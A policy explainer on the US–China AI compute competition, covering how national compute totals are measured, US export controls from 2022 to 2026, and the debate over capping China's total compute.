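# Total compute in the US–China AI competition, and whether capping China's total can preserve a US lead

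## What compute is and how a country's total is counted

Compute is the computing power that developers use to train, run and experiment with AI models. It comes from specialized chips. US companies, above all Nvidia, design most of the best ones, so the US government can restrict which of them China buys. A country's compute stock is all the AI chips it has in working order on a given date, weighted by performance. The compute ratio is US compute divided by Chinese compute, measured in the same unit and on the same date.

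Some US policymakers hold that a country's total compute, more than the quality of individual chips, decides how far it gets in AI, and that the United States can stay ahead by holding China's total down. In an August letter to the Commerce Secretary, John Moolenaar, chairman of the House Select Committee on China, proposed capping China's total at 10% of US compute (House Select Committee on China, 2025). Moolenaar, writing for the committee again in December, called aggregate compute "the single most decisive factor in advanced AI development" (House Select Committee on China, 2025). Barath Harithas disagrees in *Securing the AGI Laurel*, a paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. Harithas argues that national totals matter less than whether China can gather enough chips in one place for a single laboratory to match the best American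 ones, which it might do even with a much smaller national total.

Estimates of the ratio also differ. CSIS projected that the United States would have 14.3 million AI chips and China 4.6 million at the end of 2025, about three to one (a heading in the same paper gives 4.8 million for China, but the items under it add up to 4.6 million). *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026) puts the US advantage at about nine to one. *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (Institute for Progress, 2025) puts it at 21 to 49 times for chips made in 2026, if the United States exports none and nobody smuggles any. Much of this spread comes from differences in what is counted, rather than from missing data. Estimates can count chips or their speed, cover one year's production or everything in service, and include or exclude chips that a Chinese company rents in Malaysia from China's total.

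### What an AI chip does

In practice, an AI model is a very long list of numbers. Running it means multiplying and adding those numbers with others that represent the user's text, billions of times. Each multiplication or addition is called a FLOP. An ordinary processor does a few FLOPs at a time, while an AI chip does many thousands.

A chip's quality depends mostly on three properties. The first is processing speed, measured in FLOP per second. This speed depends on the number format, which sets how many bits the chip uses for each number. The common formats are FP16, FP8 and FP4, which use 16, 8 and 4 bits. Using fewer bits makes the arithmetic faster but less exact.

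A chip's speed is close to useless as a figure unless the number format is also given. Nvidia rates the H100, a chip it released in 2022, at about 990 trillion operations per second in the 16-bit format FP16 and about 1,980 trillion in the 8-bit format FP8. CSIS gives roughly 4,000 trillion for the same chip, which Nvidia's specifications list only for FP8 with a shortcut that skips over zeros. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department office that runs US export controls, avoids this problem by using total processing performance (TPP). TPP multiplies the speed by the number of bits in the format, so the H100 scores about 15,800 in either format (990 × 16, or 1,980 × 8).

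Memory bandwidth is how fast data can travel between the processor and the high-bandwidth memory (HBM) stacked beside it. A fast processor with slow memory spends much of its time waiting for data. Interconnect, the third property, is the set of links that carry data between chips. It matters because no single chip can hold or train a frontier model, so a developer has to make thousands of them work as one machine. BIS uses all three properties in its rules, along with performance density, which is roughly TPP per square millimeter of chip.

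In December 2025, the Institute for Progress compared Nvidia's H200, from 2024, with Huawei's Ascend 910C, then China's best chip. The H200 was about 32% faster at processing and had 50% more memory bandwidth. *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute*, by Blablová and Rahman, puts the bandwidth of Huawei's interconnect at less than half that of Nvidia's NVLink.

The H200 was already a generation old by then. The gap with Nvidia's leading chips is much larger, at five to eight times, according to David Feith of the Hudson Institute, a think tank. Feith wrote in 2026 that Huawei's new Ascend 950PR still trailed the H100.

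### What compute is for

Training sets the model's numbers. The developer feeds in enormous amounts of text and adjusts the numbers after each batch. All the chips in a cluster work on this one job and constantly exchange results. CSIS estimates that training GPT-4, OpenAI's flagship model of 2023, took about 25,000 chips. Processing speed is usually the limit on training.

The Institute for Progress explains that inference, which means running a finished model to answer requests, is more often limited by memory bandwidth. The model writes its answer a piece at a time, and the chip has to fetch the model's numbers from memory again for each piece. More inference compute lets a company serve more users and lets a model work longer on each request, which tends to improve the answer.

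Developers use the rest for research experiments, which are mostly small trial runs that test a new design or training method before anyone commits a large cluster to it. *Global Compute and National Security* (2025), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), another Washington think tank, counts these experiments among the main advantages of a large stock because improvements in efficiency come from them. Parrack goes further and expects experiments and inference to merge. Once AI systems do research themselves, more compute means more researchers as well as more experiments for them to run.

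The same chip can do all three jobs, and owners move chips between them as demand changes. So a national total is an upper limit on what a country could put into any one use. It is a poor guide to the size of the country's largest training run, which is what Harithas cares about.

### Purchases, additions and working stock

A country's total compute can mean everything it has ever bought, what it added this year, or what still works. These measures can give quite different ratios between the US and China.

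Suppose two countries each buy 100 identical chips in the first year. Country A then doubles its purchases every year, to 200, 400 and 800, while Country B keeps buying 100. Each chip lasts three years, so by the end of the fourth year the first batch is gone in both countries.

| At the end of year 4 | Country A | Country B | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cumulative purchases | 1,500 | 400 | 3.75 |
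| Additions in year 4 | 800 | 100 | 8 |
| Working stock | 1,400 | 300 | 4.7 |

When one side is growing faster, comparing yearly additions gives the largest ratio and comparing cumulative purchases gives the smallest. The Institute for Progress's figure of 21 to 49 times is a ratio of yearly additions. The ratio of stocks would reach that level only after several years at the same pace, once older chips made up a negligible share of each stock.

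One year's purchases can greatly increase a country's total if its existing stock of chips is small. In 2025, three Chinese firms had outstanding orders for more than 1.3 million of Nvidia's H20, a slower chip made for the Chinese market. Filling those orders would have more than doubled the number of H20s in China, according to the Institute for Progress.

Working stock is the quantity that matters for what a country can do today, and it is the hardest to measure. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, one of the most detailed public counts, adds up chips sold, smuggled and rented but does not subtract chips that have failed. Nobody publishes national failure rates.

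Whether a chip counts as "working" also depends on what it is used for. The Institute for Progress finds that recent generations of chips were used to train frontier models for about four years on average, and expects that period to shorten because Nvidia now releases a new generation roughly every year. A chip that is too slow for frontier training can still be used to answer requests for years.

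### Converting chips into a common unit

To add up different chips, analysts convert them into equivalents of one well-known model, usually the H100. ChinaTalk uses a method from the research group Epoch AI, which divides a chip's peak speed in 8-bit arithmetic by the H100's. Nvidia rates the H20 at 296 trillion operations per second, compared with 1,979 trillion for the H100, so one H20 counts as 0.15 H100-equivalents. The other values here are calculated from ChinaTalk's unit counts and totals, except the B200's, which ChinaTalk states directly.

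| Chip | Designer | H100-equivalents per chip |
|---|---|---|
| H20 | Nvidia | 0.15 |
| A100 | Nvidia | 0.32 |
| Ascend 910B | Huawei | 0.34 |
| Ascend 910C | Huawei | 0.77 |
| H100, H800 | Nvidia | 1 |
| B200 | Nvidia | about 2.5 |

Converting chips to H100-equivalents can change a comparison a great deal. The 4.6 million chips that CSIS counts for China include 1.9 million that Nvidia made for China in 2024 and 2025, mostly H20s. If all 1.9 million were H20s, they would come to 285,000 H100-equivalents. The three-to-one ratio is a plain count of chips, so it understates the US advantage in processing speed, as CSIS points out.

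Some authors prefer to count in B300-equivalents. The B300 is the top chip of Nvidia's Blackwell generation, which followed the Hopper generation of the H100 and H200. In FP8, one B300 equals roughly 2.5 H100s. Blackwell chips can also calculate in FP4, which Hopper and Huawei chips cannot, and a B300 runs three times as fast in FP4 as in FP8. The Institute for Progress's range of 21 to 49 comes from this difference. The lower figure applies if US companies use their Blackwell chips in FP8, and the higher one if they make full use of FP4. In December 2025 the institute thought FP8 the better guide, because it knew of no frontier company that trained large models in FP4.

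H100 equivalents measure only peak arithmetic speed, not memory, interconnect, software or reliability. The standard example is the H20, whose processing speed Nvidia cut to satisfy the export rules while leaving its memory bandwidth high. It counts as less than a sixth of an H100, yet ChinaTalk judges it arguably the better chip for inference. The conversion probably overstates Huawei's chips. Their value of 0.77 or 0.34 holds only if they reach their advertised speed in a working cluster, and the Institute for Progress describes their software as prone to malfunction.

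### Where the chips stand and who uses them

A company can use chips it does not own, including chips in another country, by renting them through a cloud provider. Export lawyers call this remote access. In one of the largest cases, ByteDance, the Chinese parent of TikTok, rents chips from the US cloud company Oracle at a cluster in Johor, Malaysia. A count by location would assign the cluster's chips to Malaysia, a count by user would assign the chips ByteDance rents to China, and a count by owner would assign Oracle's chips to the United States.

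Published figures use all three methods, and the method is often not stated. Carnegie Endowment (2026) counts by location and puts almost three-quarters of the world's advanced AI clusters in the United States as of May 2025. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* counts by owner, using Epoch AI's data to assign US cloud companies about 16 million (80%) of the 20 million H100-equivalents sold since 2022. Chinese customers use some of those 16 million, but the post's estimate of how many is wide, from 670,000 to 9 million.

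The choice of method matters more for China because its total is smaller. ChinaTalk's central estimate, which runs to about the start of 2026, is 2.8 million H100-equivalents, of which about 1 million are abroad. China's share of the 20 million sold worldwide is therefore 14% if chips are counted by user and 9% if they are counted by location. Including the 1 million in China's total means subtracting them from other countries' totals, so that no chip is counted twice.

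### US controls from October 2022 to November 2026

The figures in this field make sense only against the rules in force at the time, which changed often.

- October 2022: BIS restricted exports to China of the A100 and other chips above set levels of processing speed and interconnect, and Nvidia designed the A800 and H800, with slower links, to stay below them.
- October 2023: BIS closed that gap with the package that Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips* describes, in force from November 17, and Nvidia responded with the H20.
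- December 2024: BIS extended the controls to high-bandwidth memory and to more chipmaking equipment.
- January 2025: The Biden administration issued the AI diffusion rule, which, as CNAS notes, capped compute exports to most countries in the world.
- April 2025: The Trump administration stopped sales of the H20 to China.
- May 2025: BIS announced that it would not enforce the diffusion rule.
- July 2025: The administration let H20 sales resume, over the objections in the House Select Committee on China's *Moolenaar Warns Against Undermining U.S. AI Advantage in Nvidia-China Review* (2025).
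- November 2025: The administration decided against exporting a reduced Blackwell chip, which press reports called the B30A.
- December 2025: News reports said that the Commerce Department would allow exports of the H200.
- January 2026: BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) moved the H200 and its equivalents from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review, with a limit on volume relative to US shipments.
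- May 2026: BIS confirmed, as Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits* reports, that companies with headquarters in China need a license for advanced chips even at sites abroad, a requirement dating from November 2023.
- November 2026: BIS began to require licenses for advanced chips in data centers that provide "significant" compute to Chinese-headquartered companies, and for most shipments of such chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

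## The case for capping a rival's total compute

US export rules mostly limit which chips China can buy. Only the January 2026 rule on the H200 also limits how many. A buyer who cannot get fast chips can compensate by buying more slow ones. In August 2025 Moolenaar, writing for the House Select Committee on the CCP, called this danger "death by a thousand sub-threshold chips".

Three Chinese firms had 1.3 million H20s on order in 2025. At 0.15 H100-equivalents each, those chips would have come to about 195,000 H100-equivalents. That is roughly 70% of the processing speed of Colossus, a data center in Memphis owned by Elon Musk's company xAI. In *China's AI Chip Deficit*, a December 2025 analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), McGuire described Colossus as the largest data center then operating, with the equivalent of about 275,000 H200s.

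Moolenaar's second letter for the House Select Committee on the CCP (2025), dated December 12, objected to judging China's progress by comparing individual servers. According to press reports, White House officials had compared two very large servers, Huawei's CloudMatrix 384 and Nvidia's NVL72, before approving H200 sales, and found that they performed about equally well. Moolenaar conceded that Huawei's machine performs better on a single-server benchmark, but pointed out that it needs more than five times as many chips (384 against 72). A country that is short of chips can build only a few such machines. Even on generous assumptions about Huawei's output, McGuire expects fewer than 5,000 CloudMatrix systems by 2027, against almost 300,000 comparable Nvidia systems.

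This is a good argument against comparing single servers, but it doesn't establish that total compute is "the single most decisive factor". Moolenaar offers little direct evidence for that in the letter, apart from a report that DeepSeek, a leading Chinese AI company, was relying on smuggled Nvidia chips. McGuire gives more of a reason, arguing that China equals or surpasses the United States in data, research talent, algorithms, applications and electricity, so the US lead rests only on computing power. Tarun Chhabra of Anthropic, the US company that makes the Claude models, made a more careful claim to a Senate committee in December 2025, calling access to chips and chipmaking tools the most significant "controllable" factor that could let China close the gap (Chhabra 2025). That could be true even if talent mattered more, because Washington can block chip shipments much more easily than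 it can weaken China's research talent.

### What a larger total pays for

Supporters of a cap think all of a country's chips matter, not just those used for its largest training run. If only that run mattered, it would be strange to cap the national total, because no country puts all its chips into one run.

AI laboratories use a large part of their compute for research. Phillips-Robins (2025), in *Don't Panic Yet Over AI Chip Sales to China*, notes that OpenAI used most of its compute in 2024 for research, rather than for training or running its public models. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper on the competition with China, uses this to answer the common objection that a chip shortage will simply push Chinese laboratories to invent more efficient methods. Anthropic replies that finding such methods takes many experiments. A laboratory with more chips can run more experiments, and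 it also gains more from each discovery because it can apply it to more chips.

A larger total can also support more companies. The Institute for Progress says one of the main benefits of a compute lead is having more well-resourced frontier companies, including cloud providers, which need chips to hold their share of the world market. McGuire calculates that if Nvidia sold China three million H200s in 2026 and Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu and ByteDance split them equally, each would get 750,000, enough to build a data center almost three times as powerful as Colossus.

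Phillips-Robins describes serving users as a compounding return, because more chips make better products, which earn revenue that companies can put back into research. McGuire adds that chips affect who serves the rest of the world. In December 2025 McGuire knew of no large AI cluster outside China that a Chinese company both owned and operated. Chinese cloud companies can rent chips abroad, but they have had too few of their own to build data centers there. McGuire expects these companies to offer subsidized ones to developing countries if the United States relaxes its controls.

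The military and industrial argument concerns chips that are no longer good enough for frontier training. Alasdair Phillips-Robins and Tan mention military systems, intelligence analysis and industrial robots as uses for such chips in *The Right Way to Sell Chips to China* (AI Frontiers, 2026). According to Anthropic, the Chinese military already buys DeepSeek models to coordinate swarms of unmanned vehicles.

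Parrack tries to quantify this kind of use by assuming that the United States has 9 units of compute and China has 1. If each country uses half a unit for AI research, China has 0.5 units left for everything else and the United States has 8.5, or 17 times as much. Parrack treats this remaining compute as AI workers, which could fill jobs across the economy or defend computer networks, with several defenders for each Chinese attacker. The calculation assumes that both countries' models are about equally good and cost about the same to run, and that the United States matches China's research compute only once. If three American companies each matched it separately, the United States would have 15 times as much compute left as China.

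### A fixed ratio or the largest possible gap

People who agree that China's total compute matters can disagree about how large the US advantage should be. Some want to keep it at a chosen level and sell China as much compute as that allows. Others want it to be as large as possible, which means selling China little or none.

Phillips-Robins and Tan want the fixed ratio, and they present it as a return to older policy. Before 2022, they write, the United States generally tried to stay one or two generations ahead in key technologies. The Biden administration abandoned that approach, and Jake Sullivan, then national security adviser, said the country would "maintain as large of a lead as possible" in some of them, including advanced chips. The second Trump administration has moved back toward selling older products. Phillips-Robins and Tan take that decision as given. To limit the damage,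 they propose selling only chips that perform about as well as those China already makes in quantity, and capping the number so that the United States keeps about eight or nine times China's compute. They estimate that the ratio was between 9 and 12 to 1 in April 2026, so their target would let it fall slightly in exchange for sales.

A fixed ratio lets China's total grow in proportion to the US total. If the United States has 100 units of compute and the target is 8 to 1, China may have 12.5. If the US total doubles to 200, China's allowance doubles to 25, and American companies can sell China whatever part of the increase it doesn't get elsewhere. Chinese laboratories would have more compute every year but would still be as far behind in relative terms.

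CFR's McGuire, the Institute for Progress and Anthropic all want the United States to make the ratio of its compute to China's as high as it can. McGuire estimates that three million H200s would give China more computing power in 2026 than its own factories could supply in any year before 2028 or 2029. The Institute for Progress found that unlimited H200 sales would cut the US advantage in chips made in 2026 from 21–49 times to 1.2–6.7 times. Besides limits on direct sales, Anthropic wants the government to stop smuggling, close off Chinese companies' access to data centers abroad and tighten controls on chipmaking equipment. These limits would still allow the United States to sell chips to other countries. In *AI Exports and the Dream of a “Tech West”*, a commentary for the American Enterprise Institute (AEI), Fedasiuk (2026) wants the United States to export its compute to the world, "just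 not to China".

The two groups also disagree about what a sale adds. The Institute for Progress expects US chips to add to China's total rather than replace Chinese ones, because Chinese factories cannot meet demand and Beijing will make companies buy whatever those factories produce. Phillips-Robins agrees that millions of H200s would be dangerous, but thinks that if the number stayed in the low hundreds of thousands, many would replace Nvidia chips that Chinese developers would otherwise have smuggled in or rented in places like Malaysia. Both can be right, because the chips Phillips-Robins expects a sale to replace are American, not Chinese. A small sale might therefore add very little to China's total, while a large one would far exceed what China could have smuggled or rented.

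Moolenaar's position is somewhere between those of the two groups. In the August letter, he called for an "ever-widening gap" but also for a ceiling on China's compute at 10% of the US total. He would allow some sales below that ceiling because they keep China dependent on American hardware. These positions are consistent only if the gap means the absolute difference. When the US total goes from 100 to 200 and China's from 10 to 20, the difference grows from 90 to 180, but the ratio stays at ten to one. The ratio would widen only if China stayed below its ceiling.

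People who agree that China's total compute matters may still disagree about whether to rent it chips. A writer at Just Security, an online law and policy journal, argues that the computing power China can marshal is ultimately what matters, but recommends renting it compute through the cloud because rental earns money and gives Washington lasting leverage. Rented chips are part of China's total if we count compute by who uses it.

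### Why supporters think the next few years matter most

The value of going from 8 to 1 to 12 to 1 is hard to judge. If AI improves gradually, it may be worth less than the export revenue. Many in the maximum-gap camp expect faster progress through recursive self-improvement, the use of AI to build the next generation of AI. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, published in December 2026, treats recursive self-improvement as the central disagreement in the debate. Anthropic and many who favor strict controls think that full self-improvement, with models building their successors unaided, could give the leader a decisive advantage. Jensen Huang of Nvidia sees it as another step in the normal course of AI development.

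The argument from a limited window starts with a point Parrack also makes, that once AI systems do research themselves, more chips mean more researchers. The extra researchers build better AI researchers, which speed progress up again, so a country that enters this period with a large compute lead could pull away. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, thinks the process has begun. His September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei 2026), says that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because of its growing ability to build its successors. Anthropic had argued in May that the United States was at least several months ahead and might lock in a lead of 12 to 24 months by 2028 if it acted quickly.

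Chips last for years, so those sold to China before the critical period can still add to its compute during that period. Phillips-Robins and Tan note that DeepSeek probably trained its 2025 models partly on Nvidia chips imported before the controls tightened in 2023. Likewise, an H200 that reaches China in 2026 could still be in use in 2028.

US policy may also have less effect as China's own factories improve. Rhodium Group compares compute installed in the United States with all the compute available to Chinese firms, and estimates that strict enforcement would raise the ratio in 2027 from 6 to 12. By 2030 the ratio could be anywhere from 5 to 17, depending mostly on Chinese production. On those figures, controls make the most predictable difference early. Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy (2026), in *The Compute Coalition*, also see a narrow window for democracies, but they worry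 as much about slow permits and grid connections, which could limit the US side of the ratio by holding back American data centers even if China bought nothing.

A lead could also give the United States time to work on safety. In a February 2025 interview with ChinaTalk, Amodei suggested that if the United States were two years ahead, it could perhaps use six months of that lead to make its own systems safe. Amodei said this might not work, but saw export controls as the best way to create the margin. By November 2026 the idea was part of a plan. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) called for slowing AI development enough to get through its most dangerous stretch, while "holding the line on export controls" and seeking an agreement with China on safety. As Rhodium Group summarizes the reasoning, if self-improving AI is dangerous enough to need speed limits, the United States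 can accept them only if China slows down too. AEI's *The US Can Slow Down AI and Stay Ahead of China* also makes a US slowdown conditional on Chinese restraint.

A lead of only several months is too short for this version of the argument, because a country cannot give up six of them and still be ahead. It would first have to lengthen its lead. Parrack avoids this problem by measuring the lead in compute instead of months. A leading American laboratory has about 3.5 times the compute of a Chinese counterpart, and Parrack estimates that this makes its research about 1.9 times as fast when their models are equally good. The American laboratory could therefore match the Chinese one's pace with part of its chips and use the rest for safety and security. Parrack warns that this works only if China cannot steal the results, and that American laboratories are not on course to keep out a determined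 state.

The plan is also diplomatically difficult because it asks China to cooperate on safety while the United States restricts its access to chips. In his September essay, Amodei asked Washington not to sell China powerful chips or chipmaking equipment. Beijing responded with hostility, Stan (2026) reported in *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*. Anthropic thinks a large American lead would improve the prospects for safety talks with China.

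### Commercial interests

AI companies that favor controls would also gain from them. Controls make it harder for Chinese laboratories, which compete with Anthropic for customers, to train and serve models. Fewer sales to China could also leave more chips for American buyers, because H200s and the newer Blackwell chips compete for much of the same memory and manufacturing capacity, according to the Institute for Progress. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) noted in September that Anthropic was already winning the AI race and was preparing to sell shares to the public.

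Moolenaar cites the benefit to American companies as a reason for the policy. In his August letter, he wrote that selling China chips even moderately better than its own would directly undermine Google, Microsoft, Amazon, OpenAI, Anthropic and other US firms, and he asked that these firms get priority over Chinese buyers.

Anthropic has given up some business in line with its position. Chhabra told the Senate that in September 2025 Anthropic became the only frontier company to refuse service to firms anywhere that are majority-owned by companies based in places like China. Nvidia has the opposite interest, since it earns money from every chip it sells in China. McGuire and Fedasiuk work at think tanks and reach much the same conclusion as Anthropic, so the case does not depend on claims by companies that would profit.

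### The two claims behind a cap

A cap on China's total compute makes sense only if total compute largely determines how far a country gets in AI and the United States can hold China's total down. If China can get the compute anyway, American companies lose sales and the US lead still shrinks. The lead also shrinks under an effective cap if a few well-supplied laboratories are enough to reach the frontier.

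The second claim covers more than export licenses. China's total compute comes from its own factories, legal imports, smuggling and chips rented abroad, and Washington directly controls only the legal imports. Phillips-Robins and Tan's approach also requires a reasonably good estimate of the total, or officials will approve or block a year's orders based on the wrong figure. Supporters of the largest possible gap can use a rougher estimate, because they would refuse most sales whatever the figure.

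Anthropic's own account shows how closely the claims depend on each other. It reports that Chinese laboratories have stayed close to the American frontier with far less compute, which looks like evidence against the first claim. Anthropic attributes this to smuggled chips, data centers abroad and distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. If Chinese laboratories have kept up mainly through smuggled and rented chips, total compute may still decide who leads, but the United States has not been holding China's total down. If they have kept up mainly through distillation, a laboratory can get close to the frontier without matching the compute used to train the original model, and a cap on chips would do less than its supporters expect.

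## Three cases against such a cap

Critics of a cap disagree with one another almost as much as with Moolenaar. Nick Corvino of ChinaTalk and Barath Harithas of CSIS think a national total is the wrong thing to limit. Nvidia's Jensen Huang thinks Washington can't hold the total down. A larger, looser group thinks compute will not decide the competition, or at least not on its own.

### Quality and concentration

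*No Jensen, Not All Compute is Created Equal* (Corvino, ChinaTalk, April 2026) compares two imaginary countries with 2 million H100-equivalents each. Nvidiana has about 1.55 million chips, including some 300,000 of the newest Nvidia models, tightly linked in a handful of data centers, and another 600,000 H100s and H800s. Huaweiopolis has about 7 million chips, but only 50,000 are among the newest, scattered over several sites, and close to 6.5 million are older or slower chips such as the H20. (At the conversion rates given earlier, both stocks come to less than 2 million, but they are close enough to each other for the example to work.) Corvino concludes that only Nvidiana can train the next generation of frontier models, however many more weak chips Huaweiopolis adds.

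One reason is that H100-equivalents usually leave out the extra speed the newest chips gain in 4-bit number formats. Corvino says developers have started training models in these formats, a practice the Institute for Progress had not yet seen four months earlier.

Corvino's second reason is memory bandwidth, which matters most in inference. Huawei's Ascend 910C can read 3.2 terabytes per second from its memory, compared with 8 for Nvidia's Blackwell chips and over 22 for the newer Vera Rubin. But the two countries have equal processing speed, and it takes about 3.25 910Cs to match one B200. Together, those 910Cs can read 10.4 terabytes per second, more than the B200's 8. Most of Huaweiopolis's chips also resemble the H20, whose strength is inference.

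The links between chips are a more serious problem for Huaweiopolis. Eight B200s can read 64 terabytes per second from their own memory but exchange only 14.4 with each other. A country with weaker chips has to split each model among more of them, so more data crosses these slower links while the processors wait. Corvino argues that each added chip therefore contributes less than the last, until extra chips contribute nothing. In extreme cases, the chips' updates to the model arrive out of sync and training fails.

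Corvino accepts that total compute matters for spreading AI through an economy, but he thinks the quality and concentration of the best chips matter far more for building the most powerful model. He therefore prefers Moolenaar's newer proposal, the SCALE Act of April 2026, to the 10% cap. As Corvino describes it, the bill would allow exports only of chips that perform at most 10% better than the best ones China already makes at scale. Officials can check that limit more easily than they can count every chip in China.

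The bill would still let China buy a very large number of chips just below the limit, which was Moolenaar's original worry. Corvino is not very worried. To make up for weak chips, Chinese companies would have to concentrate them more than any American laboratory does, and he thinks they compete too hard with one another to do that.

Harithas expects China to do that. In the CSIS paper, he compares compute to nuclear deterrence, where a country doesn't need as many weapons as its rival. He puts the largest US training clusters at about 100,000 chips and thinks China can match them, and probably also the clusters of 300,000 to 500,000 chips that he expects next. He counts 4.6 million chips in China at the end of 2025, so a cluster of 500,000 would use only about a ninth of them.

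The Chinese government has been trying to pool compute since 2022 through a national network that works somewhat like an electricity grid. It planned to put 60% of the network's capacity in designated hubs, which would still fall short of a single cluster. Harithas notes that training one model across separate data centers would require technical breakthroughs, although Chinese developers reportedly do some of it already. Beijing would also have to decide whose chips to take. In *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*, an Asia Society essay, Alvin Graylin describes Chinese laboratories as commercial rivals that compete far more than they coordinate, but adds that the state can still direct them when it sees a critical national interest.

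Corvino and Harithas both distrust national totals. Corvino thinks a total overstates China's strength, because weak chips working together deliver less than the sum of their individual speeds. Harithas thinks it understates China's strength, because China can assemble smuggled, modified and domestic chips into a few very large clusters.

Harithas's objection to a cap would also be much weaker by 2030, when a country's total compute would limit its largest training run. He cites experts who think a single frontier model could require millions of chips by then. He argues that "scale is not just an advantage; it is the game itself", and that China could not assemble that many chips from a patchwork of sources.

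According to Harithas, a cap would still be hard to enforce because China has good reason to hide its largest clusters, for example by building them at aluminum smelters or beside hydroelectric dams, where their power use would not stand out. He thinks the United States might not learn of major Chinese advances until one to two years later. Officials enforcing a cap would need to know China's total much sooner than that.

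### Whether Washington can hold the total down

Huang made his case at length in an April 2026 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. Patel asked whether it would be dangerous for China to have enough chips to train a model like Claude Mythos Preview and run millions of copies. Anthropic had kept Mythos from general release because it was so good at finding security flaws in software. Huang replied that Anthropic had trained it on a "fairly mundane" amount of fairly ordinary computing capacity, and that China has plenty of such capacity.

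Huang argues that because AI work can run in parallel, a country with slower chips can use four or ten times as many of them. This takes more electricity, but Huang treats the extra energy as free because China has so much power, including fully powered data centers that stand empty. The United States is short of power, which he says is why Nvidia works so hard on performance per watt. He also thinks Huawei's skill in networking can make up for its older memory. He believes algorithms have contributed more to AI's progress than hardware has, and he estimates that China has half the world's AI researchers.

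He thinks refusing to sell also makes the problem worse over time. If Chinese developers can't buy Nvidia chips, they buy Huawei's, which gives Huawei the scale to improve them. Chinese companies release many of their models for anyone to download. If those models run best on Chinese chips, other countries that adopt the models will have a reason to buy the chips too. Huang therefore said it would be "a horrible outcome for our nation" if DeepSeek released a model on Huawei hardware first.

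Nvidia's position in China has weakened. Kyle Chan (2026), in *Competing AI strategies for the US and China*, congressional testimony published by the Brookings Institution, cites figures from the market research firm IDC showing that Chinese designers had nearly 41% of China's AI chip market in 2025, whereas Nvidia alone had 90% or more before 2023. Huang also has some academic support. The Internet Governance Project (2026), a research group, argues that controls push China toward self-sufficiency and hurt American companies more than Chinese ones. It cites an estimate by Federal Reserve economists that export controls since 2010 have cost the affected American companies $158 billion in market value, compared with $18 billion for the Chinese targets.

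Some of Huang's facts are weak. He told Patel that China makes 60% of the world's "mainstream" chips, but Corvino points out that most of these go into products like cars and washing machines. A B200 does about 20,000 times as much arithmetic as a typical car chip, so a country would need about two billion car chips to match 100,000 B200s. Huang also said that Huawei had shipped "millions" of chips in its record year. In an analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations, McGuire assumed 800,000 for 2025, which was double the highest public estimate.

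Patel pressed Huang on an apparent contradiction. Huang had said that Nvidia would beat Huawei in China because its chips are better, but also that China would do the same things without Nvidia's chips. Huang answered that people who can't get the better product will take the only one available. That explains why Huawei sells more when Nvidia is absent. But as Patel argued, if Nvidia's chips are better and Huawei can't make enough of its own, selling Nvidia's chips to China still leaves it with more compute.

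Patel and Huang also disagreed about whether sales keep customers loyal. Patel noted that Tesla and Apple had sold excellent products in China for years without preventing the rise of Chinese cars and phones. Huang thinks computing is different, because developers build their software around one kind of chip and find it expensive to switch. Patel replied that Anthropic already runs its models on three kinds, from Nvidia, Amazon and Google.

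Huang accepts more of Moolenaar's view than the argument about sales suggests. If ten slow chips can replace a few fast ones, total compute must matter more than the quality of each chip. He also wants the United States to have the larger total. In *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026), his written testimony to the Senate Banking Committee on December 3, he said that America should get the most advanced chips first and have access to more of them than any other country.

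Huang rejects the idea that the size of the gap is decisive. He told Patel that China had already passed the threshold for the dangers Patel described. Patel denied that any such threshold exists, since extra compute always helps to train a better model or run more copies of it. In the same interview, Huang said that the United States has 100 times as much compute as anywhere else, a far larger ratio than published estimates of US and Chinese compute imply. If that were true, US policy would have held China's share well below Moolenaar's 10%.

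Nvidia has a large financial interest in this argument. China was a "massively lucrative" market for Huang, according to the Foreign Policy Research Institute's *The Ring of Global Compute and the Limits of Chip Export Controls* (2026). At the December hearing, Senator Elizabeth Warren accused him of boosting Nvidia's profits "by putting America's national security at risk" (Hendrix, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*, 2026). The Internet Governance Project acknowledges that Huang's view suits Nvidia but thinks it is right.

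*Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security* (Mollman, 2026) reported that Huang also told the senators he believes people are smuggling computers with Nvidia chips into China. He added in his written statement that no company can stop smuggling alone. If people are smuggling chips, that supports his view that China's total is hard to limit, but it weakens his claim that China already has all the chips it needs. Buyers would have little reason to smuggle Nvidia chips if Huawei could supply enough good ones.

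### Algorithms, talent, electricity and use

The day after Patel released the interview with Huang, Chan told Moolenaar's own committee that the United States would have a decisive advantage if the competition depended only on compute and the race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of what people can. Four American companies planned to spend $650 billion in 2026, while Alibaba planned to invest about $53 billion over three years. But Chan thinks Chinese policymakers care more about making AI cheap to run, getting people and companies everywhere to adopt it, and making it work in physical machines such as robots. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* had set out this view in March.

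Chinese laboratories have worked hard on efficiency because they are short of chips. Many of their models use only a small fraction of their parameters for each piece of text, and some store those parameters in 4-bit formats. American laboratories use similar methods, but Chan says they are more central to Chinese research. He accepts that Chinese companies have also distilled American models on a large scale, but thinks this can't fully explain their progress. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) attributes DeepSeek's low-cost, high-performing model to better memory management and synthetic (computer-generated) training data.

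Others would prioritize talent over chip controls. When the Trump administration blocked sales of the H20 chip to China in April 2025, Benjamin Jensen called such controls "a delaying action at best" in CSIS's *Winning the Tech Race with China Requires More than Restrictions*. He would rather the United States kept more of its foreign students, who make up over 57% of its doctoral candidates in computer science and mathematics, and spent more on education and basic research.

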